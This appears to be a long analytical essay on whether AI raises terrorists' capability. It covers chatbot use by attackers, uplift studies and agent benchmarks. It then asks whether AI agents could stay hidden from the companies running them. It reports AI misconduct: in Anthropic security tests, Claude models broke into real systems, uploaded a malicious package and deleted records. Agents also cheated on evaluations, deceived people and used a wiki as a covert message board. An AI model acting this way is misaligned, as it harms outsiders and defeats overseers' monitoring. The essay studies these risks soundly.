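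Kempkey and colleagues call it a "realistic possibility" that AI-assisted planning will raise the number of attempts in the near term, and they give the same estimate for a rise in the success rate. On the British intelligence scale they use, that phrase means a probability of roughly 40 to 50 percent. Their higher estimates apply to a future with more capable AI agents.

An attacker may have used a chatbot without getting any help from it. If half of all young adults use chatbots to look things up, about half of young plotters probably do too, even if they never learn anything useful. To show that a chatbot made an attacker more capable, researchers need evidence that the attacker would have done worse with a search engine, a manual or another person. Police rarely publish enough detail for that comparison.

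### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

In January 2025 a serving special forces soldier blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas. Police described this as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device, according to *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense by the defense analyst Ryan Brobst. The bomber had far more training than most lone actors, and nobody else died. He clearly consulted AI, but nothing made public shows that it changed the outcome.

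*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) discusses this case and two others. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for a school stabbing in May 2025. A month later, a man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York claimed he had "used AI" to help make it. Wells, a security consultant and former United Nations counterterrorism researcher, found no public case in which AI provided something that would have been difficult to get elsewhere, or made anyone significantly more capable. At least two of the three cases may not have been terrorism.

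The claim about a November 2025 bombing in Delhi is more direct. According to CSIS, Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main accused learned about making a weapon from ChatGPT and YouTube. This is an allegation, not a court's finding, and even if it is true, we can't tell whether YouTube alone would have been enough.

Researchers won't be able to answer this question from attack statistics soon, because attempts at mass violence are rare. In PIRUS-Plots, about 25 percent of attempted mass-casualty attacks killed or injured at least four people. If AI raised that share to 30 percent, researchers would need about 1,250 attempts from before the increase and another 1,250 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. PIRUS-Plots contains 244 attempts over 32 years. A modest increase could therefore go unnoticed for decades,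 so the lack of evidence that attackers' results have improved is only weak evidence that AI has made no difference.

### Why terrorists have been slow to adopt AI

Wells found that terrorists' adoption of AI had been patchy and experimental, even for propaganda, the most common use, despite government warnings since the first popular chatbots that terrorists would exploit them. The Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan attracted attention in 2024 with AI-made news bulletins, but these did not become an established method. Only about 2 percent of X posts by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025 contained AI-generated material.

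Wells compares terrorists with organized criminals, who adopted AI much faster and use it for fraud, fake identity documents and cybercrime. Lack of money or skill can't explain much of terrorists' slower adoption, since many AI tools are free and easy to use. Old-fashioned leadership can't be the whole reason either, because long-established criminal organizations with strict hierarchies have adopted AI. It also seems unlikely that online platforms are successfully removing AI-generated propaganda while they struggle to remove the ordinary kind.

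Ideology may partly explain why terrorists have used AI less than criminals, who have fewer scruples about their tools. The simplest explanation, though, is that AI has offered terrorists relatively little. A fraudster can try the same trick on thousands of people and profit if a few fall for it, but a terrorist group may get only one chance at an attack. CSIS points out that a failed experiment can embarrass the group, waste scarce resources and expose its members. Groups also have little reason to risk new methods when their usual ones work, and guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

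Terrorists' use of AI could still grow. They were slow to take up cryptocurrencies partly because the general public was slow too, but AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users. Wells therefore expects AI to appear in more investigations and prosecutions, and warns that this could simply reflect how people now look things up. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), the terrorism researcher Rueben Dass similarly expects AI to be involved in many more attacks, but doubts that it will make attacks more numerous or more successful.

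### Boko Haram's AI units

The best evidence against the view that terrorists barely use AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members of both main factions described using AI to plan operations, troubleshoot weapons, and afterwards review what had gone wrong.

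Their accounts describe an organized program in which foreign jihadists trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions set up specialist units to question AI systems and pass advice up the chain of command. Ordinary fighters generally had no access. AI systems refused some requests, but former members said that trained users often got help anyway.

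Wells relied on public cases and wrote before ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* and other articles reported Juelich's findings in July 2026. Propaganda and court records reveal little of what happens in a camp in northeast Nigeria, so Wells may have underestimated how much insurgents use AI. Juelich's study, however, provides little evidence of how common insurgent AI programs are elsewhere.

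Boko Haram's gains are harder to determine. Former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. "Trial and error can kill you," one former fighter told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." But Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities and doesn't claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The foreign contacts who taught commanders to use AI might also have taught them other skills, and the fighters were gaining experience over years of war, so former members may be crediting AI for improvements that had several causes.

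Boko Haram had already overcome many of the obstacles that stop lone actors. It had weapons, camps, experienced fighters and frequent chances to try out advice, so its members could learn from mistakes that would end a lone actor's plot. AI might therefore help a functioning insurgency more than an isolated beginner, although warnings about AI and terrorism are often about beginners.

### Finding information and making plans

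AI most clearly helps attackers by making information easier to find. In July 2026 the monitoring organization Tech Against Terrorism published a test in which researchers sent more than 2,300 requests, based on real terrorist use, to 27 AI models. DW reports that 32 percent of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. Kempkey and colleagues cite a mid-2023 test of five platforms in which 30 percent of prompts about attack planning got relevant answers. The two tests used different questions and models, so the similar figures don't show that nothing changed in three years.

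Both tests show that safeguards often fail to block an answer, but they don't show uplift, since a person might have found the same information in a web search. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person can eventually find most of it, but argues that AI makes the search faster, easier and more thorough for people who lack time or ability. Hadley worries more that a chatbot, unlike a manual, can answer follow-up questions and help when something goes wrong.

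Static instructions seem to have had limited effects. Kempkey and colleagues note that bomb-making manuals circulated freely for decades without producing a surge of sophisticated attacks, which they attribute to the difficulty of getting materials, building devices and using them undetected. AI would remove a real obstacle if people failed because nobody could answer their questions, but it would help much less if they failed because they panicked or couldn't get what they needed. CSIS leans toward the second explanation, listing stress, inexperience and logistical incompetence among the reasons that attacks fail.

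Brobst gives more weight to information. AI companies concentrate on preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, but terrorists kill thousands of people a year with ordinary weapons. Attacks often fail because of poor logistics and technical incompetence, and Brobst expects better information to reduce both. Brobst argues that the Oklahoma City bombing was far deadlier than the Boston Marathon bombing largely because of what its attackers knew.

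That comparison supports Brobst's argument less than it seems to. The article lists military training among the Oklahoma City bombers' sources of knowledge, and such training includes supervised practice as well as information. The two bombings, 18 years apart, also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of better instructions. Still, Brobst is right that making common attacks slightly more effective could cause considerable harm, even without weapons of mass destruction.

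### Can a chatbot teach practical skill?

Kenney argued that militants could learn abstract knowledge online but not the practical skill that comes from experience. A chatbot is a better test of this claim than a web page because it can respond to a learner's mistakes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports such a test with legitimate volunteers.

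In one randomized trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models or using the internet without them. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

Most tests of AI's scientific ability measure whether a model can answer questions, but this trial measured whether people could do the work. A novice with correct instructions may still misunderstand them, handle a sample badly or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. The trial also compared AI with the internet, so it measured uplift, or how much AI helps beyond what the internet already offers.

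The result doesn't rule out a useful effect. Only nine people completed the whole set, so chance had a large influence. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. A later analysis of the combined data estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling.

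The models are also more than a year old. AI has advanced greatly since mid-2025, and people have had more practice using it. Newer models may give better advice or work out better what a confused beginner needs to know. We can't tell from the trial how much this would help, because we don't know how many failures came from poor advice and how many from poor execution. To find out, someone would have to repeat the experiment with current models.

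But the volunteers worked under better conditions than a plotter would. They had a proper laboratory and didn't need to hide their work, yet about 94 percent failed to complete the set of tasks. Completing it would also fall far short of carrying out an attack. The trial therefore supports the view of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and others that practical skill remains a serious obstacle, although it can't show how long that will last.

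Studies from RAND are also mixed. Kempkey and colleagues contrast a 2024 experiment, in which AI didn't significantly improve plans for a hypothetical biological attack, with a December 2025 study that found newer models could guide users through relevant technical processes. AI may have improved between the two studies, but they used different methods and measured different things. Beginners also may not be able to follow the guidance a model gives.

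AI companies' assessments have become more cautious. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as reaching the lower of two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. These decisions determine the company's precautions. They don't measure how many novices would succeed with a model's help, but they are a reason not to be reassured about current models by a trial of much older ones.

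### Encouragement and confidence

Lack of skill isn't the only thing that keeps people from violence. If Schuurman and colleagues are right that plotters need to believe a plan is feasible, then a chatbot's encouragement could keep someone going even if its advice is poor. Dass describes how "virtual planners" in conflict zones used social media to urge people elsewhere to attack, and thinks some lone actors now turn to AI for that kind of support.

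The clearest example predates ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had told an AI "girlfriend" that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and a British court later convicted him of treason. A person can evidently confide in a machine much as others confide in a friend, but the conversations don't show what Chail would have done without the AI.

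Emily Klein, an analyst at Moonshot, a company that works against online extremism, told DW that chatbots can validate grievances and encourage people toward things they already believe. She also said there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists. Most lonely or angry people who talk to a chatbot never plan violence, and those who do may have turned to the chatbot because they were already attracted to violence. To separate the chatbot's influence from that existing attraction, researchers would need to know what similar people did without a chatbot, and nobody has that information for attackers.

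### What the provider can see

Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI lets plotters get a mentor's help without revealing the plan to another person. This isn't entirely true when a company runs the chatbot, because the company may keep the conversation, its software may flag it, and an employee may read it.

On February 10, 2026, in one of Canada's worst school shootings, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a local school. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company's automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it (O'Leary, 2026). The company had banned the account for breaking its rules but hadn't contacted the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

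After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had kept using ChatGPT through a second account after it closed the first. It had not warned anyone outside the company. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, partly because people may not mention a target, method and date in a conversation. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the first account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized, DW reported.

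Whether ChatGPT helped with the attack is a separate question. In September the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the shooter's conversations with the chatbot. *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) noted that the magazine didn't disclose its sources, and that the article had drawn attention to ChatGPT's possible role in coaching the shooter. OpenAI has since lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*). In November British Columbia's attorney general called newly reported conversations about guns "deeply disturbing" (The Canadian Press, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*, 2026).

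The evidence that the shooter consulted ChatGPT is strong. But the public evidence doesn't yet establish that the shooter learned something from ChatGPT that made the attack possible or deadlier, or would have given up without its encouragement, so we can't conclude that it changed the outcome. OpenAI's missed opportunity to alert the police is much better documented, though a report wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack, since many attackers were already known to the authorities.

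Companies can't simply report everyone who says something alarming. Suppose a provider has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning violence, and its software flags 90 percent of those plotters and 0.1 percent of everyone else. The software would flag 450 plotters and about 500,000 other people, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users would be plotters. Human reviewers can narrow the list, but if they report too many people, they invade the privacy of harmless users and send the police more tips than they can investigate.

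After an arrest, chat records may also help convict a plotter and show investigators how far the plan had gone. According to DW, one expert told a British parliamentary inquiry that court filings increasingly contain conversations in which suspects asked AI systems for instructions or approval. These records are less useful for preventing an attack unless someone reads them in time.

The overall effect on secrecy depends on whether people talk to chatbots in addition to other people or instead of them. Suppose a friend who hears about a plot reports it 30 percent of the time, and a chatbot's provider does so 20 percent of the time. If the plotter confides in both, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is

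1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44 percent

If the plotter talks only to the chatbot, the chance falls to 20 percent, lower than if the plotter had told only the friend. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But many plots are discovered through tips, so if lonely plotters increasingly confide in chatbots, providers will have to notice and report some of what friends and acquaintances would once have heard.

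## Would an AI agent have the skill and judgement that human plotters lack?

Someone who gets advice from a chatbot still has to do the work, and many plotters fail at it. An AI agent does the work for them, though it needs people or robots for anything physical. Agents already have far more technical knowledge than almost any plotter, and they don't get tired or discouraged. But they still make poor decisions in long projects where mistakes have serious consequences and success is hard to judge, as in most violent plots.

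### Technical knowledge and long software tasks

AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they rarely lack technical knowledge that people have written down. In software, they also have much of the practical skill that Kenney found militants lacked, because developers can train them on programming tasks that a computer can mark.

*Progress Report* (2026), by the evaluator METR, covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, including finding security flaws, speeding up programs and rebuilding existing ones. In a test called MirrorCode, agents had to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They succeeded with some programs that would take a person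 weeks.

Other long projects have had mixed results. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude agents to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system, according to *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. In January 2026 the software company Cursor used a large team of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to build a web browser. Fortune (2026) described the browser as buggy and incomplete.

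The usual summary measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a logistic curve to the agent's results. One way to write the curve is

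P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50 percent. Because the horizon is measured in human time, an agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish or fail a ten-hour task in minutes.

A plotter with one chance would want better than even odds. If *β* is 1, an agent with a ten-hour horizon has an 80 percent chance of success only on tasks of two and a half hours or less, and a 95 percent chance only on those of about half an hour or less.

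Cheating makes the horizon harder to interpret. eWeek (2026) reports that when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test. Finding a way to cheat can take real skill, but an agent that only makes tasks look finished would often fail at a project outside a test.

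These results go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented an update to METR's measurements. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article puts the doubling time in METR's earlier plot at four months, which would mean an eightfold increase in a year.

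Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks.

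*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. It compares extrapolations from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated task length is 33 times what OpenAI found internally and 41 times what Google found. Differences in how people chose and timed the tasks could explain some of this gap. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a weeks-long horizon on tidy programming tasks can run any project that takes weeks.

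Tests outside programming support this caution. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives agents 122 long tasks from 55 lines of work. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9 percent, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4 percent (tied with the Chinese model Kimi 3.1 Pro) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.6 percent. Gemini's overall score was higher, at 77.4 percent, which suggests that it often did most of a task but got something wrong. Even so, hardly any human could pass two fifths of a test that spans so many professions.

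### Persistence

Human plotters may need confidence in their plan to keep going, but an agent doesn't. It can try the same step hundreds of times without getting bored or questioning whether the project is worthwhile after a failure. Many human plotters talk about their plans because they need approval or fame. An agent has no obvious need for either, unless its training or instructions create one.

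Persistence still costs money, and Cursor's browser project was expensive because it ran many agents for a long time. METR has tried to measure how much one can usefully spend on an agent before human work becomes better value. It used a public contest in which people try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the limit for individual models was a few thousand dollars at most, while people had put an estimated $250,000 worth of effort into the contest.

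The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle. One from GPT-5.5 was clever, but most of the others only adjusted settings. An agent that never gives up can therefore spend a lot of money on small variations of one approach, when a discouraged person might have stopped and thought of a different one.

### When there is no second chance

Quick feedback can turn a mediocre success rate into a very good one. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing a task, can tell at once whether it worked, and can try again at no cost. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in four is

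1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94 percent

Now suppose a project has four such steps in a row, and the agent gets only one attempt at each. Its chance of completing the project is

0.5⁴ ≈ 6 percent

With the same skill, an agent can correct its mistakes more easily in some tasks than in others. When fixing a program, it can usually run the program, see the error and change the code. Mistakes in a violent plot tend to be harder to correct, because they may alert the police, use up scarce supplies or injure the plotter, and some show only at the end.

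In its original study of time horizons, METR listed 16 such complications, which it called "messiness". According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, they include mistakes that can't be undone, resources that run out, and results that are hard to measure or could have some other cause. Messiness lowered AI models' performance more than people's. But models were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on neat ones, so this is a lag and may not be a permanent limit.

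The lag probably has something to do with training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and gets a reward for success, works best when a computer can check the answer. It's harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm. METR's update in November 2026 included two tasks that depend heavily on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

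Neither task has much to do with violence, but METR's earlier study of the companies' internal models is more directly relevant. It found that agents were significantly worse at work that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an adversary would do.

### Agents that run businesses

AI agents have so far been bad at starting businesses, which is a useful and lawful way to test their judgment. The work takes weeks or months, nobody supplies a list of steps, and the agent has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes.

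The research group Bottleneck Labs told seven AI agents, each based on a leading model, to make as much money as possible. Each agent had a computer, a bank account with $300 and a way to take payments. After 72 hours their combined revenue was zero, according to Build Fast with AI's *7 AI Agents Got $300 Each. They Earned $0* (2026). Three days is very little time to find a customer, and many people would also have earned nothing. The test had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that the agents were worse at this than a typical person.

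The startup Andon Labs has run longer tests. In April 2026 it gave Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, $21,000 to operate a café in Stockholm. Human baristas served the customers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with suppliers.

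When it then had to run the café, Mona ordered too much bread on some days. On others it ordered too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, though some of the spending was on setup. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited memory, because once an old order drops out of the text the model can process, Mona no longer takes it into account.

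Six months later the café still wasn't profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café brings in.

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco has done no better. Its AI agent, Luna, chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had to be reminded of the attendance policy it had written. In September a visiting reporter found no customers, and the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

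The Decoder reports that when researchers at Princeton had models run an imaginary startup for 500 simulated days in CEO-Bench, only three finished with more money than they started with. In the Alpha Arena contests, eight leading AI systems each got $10,000 per contest to trade American technology stocks for two weeks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May that in contests like these, most systems lost money, traded too much, and made very different decisions when given identical instructions.

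Many human traders lose money too, and plenty of cafés run by people fail. A violent plot also doesn't have to make a profit, which is hard to do when customers can choose a competitor. The agents' ordinary mistakes are more relevant, because an agent that loses track of what it has bought, or of its own rules, would have trouble with any long project that depended on them. Human plotters make similar mistakes, but better record-keeping could fix much of Mona's problem, and software engineers have a strong commercial reason to build it.

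### Break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

In the business tests, agents had the right goal but pursued it badly. In a series of accidents at Anthropic, agents harmed outsiders while skillfully pursuing harmless assignments.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis. The models were supposed to retrieve a secret piece of information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. They ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released models.

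The incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and later Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Each of the seven runs included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and got into a security company's live database. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, though Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. The repository removed the package within an hour. Mythos 5 had spent most of the session trying to upload it, and ran out of time while preparing another.

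During the incident, Mythos 5 mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. To test whether the model could recognize evidence to the contrary, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of information from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion following only about 1 in every 100 of its actions.

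Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. With stronger signs at one decision point that the internet was real, the model stated in its reasoning that it was real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of runs either way. It abandoned its original route only when it received an explicit message that it was dealing with the public internet.

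Reminders about which systems the model could touch became less effective within a few turns. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs its instructions.

The other models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional one. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded it was a copy of the entire internet, and stopped as soon as it discovered the error. It kept going in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after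 trying and failing to abandon the task.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it attributed them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

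Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. The model had internet access on purpose in that test, so a badly configured connection isn't the whole explanation.

Newer models seem safer, though not reliably safe. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it isn't clear how they would behave in a real system.

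These models had technical skill and persistence that very few human plotters could match, and they harmed outsiders without any grievance or wish to do harm. METR saw milder versions of this behavior more widely, with agents routinely overstepping their limits or deceiving people to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

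Recklessness probably increases the number of harmful attempts, because a reckless agent doesn't stop where a more careful one would. It should also make a long plan against watchful opponents more likely to fail, since an agent that explains away signs of trouble won't change course in time. However, harm to bystanders doesn't depend on whether the plan succeeds.

### From software to physical work

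Agents became good at programming through huge amounts of practice with immediate feedback. Physical skills are harder to learn this way because each attempt takes time and materials, and conditions vary between workshops. Much of the relevant knowledge has also never been written down, so an agent that had read every published procedure would still lack it.

Andon Labs' agents get around this by hiring people. When the café needed a barista, the agent in charge advertised the job, read résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, Fortune reported in June 2026. This works well for making coffee because many people already know how to do it. For unusual or delicate work, an agent would have to find someone with the right experience or teach a beginner remotely. The trial with biology novices gave little sign that models from mid-2025 could teach this way well, though current models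 may be better.

Robots could eventually remove the need for people to do physical work, but for now they mostly do simple jobs in prepared surroundings. Two recent examples are jobs that most adults could learn in a day. PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026) describes AI-guided arms that fill meal trays, which earlier robots couldn't do because food manufacturers use so many recipes and ingredients. In November 2026 the Chinese company Agibot had six humanoid robots work a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store, and two of them didn't perform well enough to be kept on, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026).

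An agent's advantages are therefore greatest where it can do harm entirely through computers. It would still need skilled people for skilled physical work, and they might ask what the work was for.

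## Could an AI agent stay hidden and obtain money, equipment and help?

An AI agent does not live with anyone who might notice what it is doing, and it has no obvious reason to boast about it. But it usually works on computers that a company controls, and the company can record every action the agent takes and often the reasoning it writes down. An agent also lacks a body and a legal name, which human plotters take for granted.

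### Confidants, informants and accomplices

In PIRUS-Plots, the first lead in just over half of the foiled mass-casualty plots came from social media or from tips by the community, relatives and friends. An AI agent would leave few such leads because it has no family, housemates or neighbors and no obvious need for approval or fame.

Other ways of discovering plots have closer counterparts for AI agents. Police sometimes uncover a plot while investigating an unrelated crime, and engineers might look into an agent because it cheated on a routine task. The counterpart of a sting is a staged test, in which researchers give an agent a chance to misbehave and watch what it does. As with a sting, it's hard to know whether the subject would have done the same thing without the setup. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) notes that METR put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misbehavior.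 METR relied more on incidents that companies had reported and on cheating in its own evaluations. Newer models also show signs of recognizing tests, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this may be more common than the company believes.

A human conspiracy becomes riskier with each member, since any of them might go to the police. Copies of one AI model may be less likely to betray each other because they have the same training, but they still have to communicate to work together, which leaves traces. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they solved tasks. OpenAI apparently knew for months before the public did. A company that discovers misbehavior may keep it to itself, just as a friend who hears about a plot may tell nobody.

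### Records and written reasoning

After agents broke into outside systems during its security tests, Anthropic could search transcripts, its records of what its models did and wrote, while investigators of a human plot have to piece together what happened from witnesses, phones and receipts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. When a fourth came to light, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

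No police force has such complete records of human suspects, but records help only if somebody reads them. Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026, until August. Reading all 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 380 years of full-time work, so companies have to leave most of the reading to AI systems. The models in these incidents apparently hadn't tried to hide anything, so the search is better evidence that a company can find reckless behavior than that it can find careful deception.

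Investigators could also gain an advantage from reading an AI agent's written reasoning, since they can't read a human suspect's thoughts. A language model does limited computation for each piece of text it produces, so to work through a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. METR found that the most capable models at the four companies it studied couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without doing this. It concluded that monitoring this text was likely to work, and that real monitoring systems, though they varied in quality, had caught many instances of harmful behavior.

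The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look readable. Such training might lead a model to write reasoning that had little to do with how it reached its decisions. Future models may be built differently, so the finding may not hold for them.

An AI agent's reasoning may be honest and still contain nothing that looks like a confession. During its break-in, Claude Mythos 5 mostly described the real internet as a simulation, so a search of its reasoning for malicious intent would have found very little. The record of its actions, however, showed a serious problem. Human investigators have a similar problem with a suspect who sincerely believes that an attack is justified, but people seldom leave such a detailed record of their private justifications.

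All this assumes that a responsible company runs the agent. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and whoever runs such a model decides what to record. But if that person has ordered the agent to do harm, the plot again involves a human, who has relatives and acquaintances and may want fame. This person may not need accomplices if the agent does all the work, but they could still tell a friend about the plot.

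### METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR (2025) announced plans in late 2025 to regularly assess whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. The first assessment was the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do and how the companies used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, got that company's approval to disclose particular facts, and then published its conclusions about all four.

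METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant scale from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. By "motive" METR meant that agents might attempt harmful actions, which doesn't require anything like a terrorist's hatred. METR was judging what agents could have done, not reporting that any had done it.

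Moody argues that talk of agents going "rogue" anthropomorphizes them and obscures the real issues. METR's term is less dramatic than it sounds, since it covers any agents running without human knowledge or permission, even if one of them started the deployment while pursuing an assigned task too zealously.

How much protection METR's finding offers depends on how long the harm would take. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance each week of discovering an unauthorized deployment. The chance that it stays hidden for *w* weeks is

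P(hidden) = 0.95ʷ

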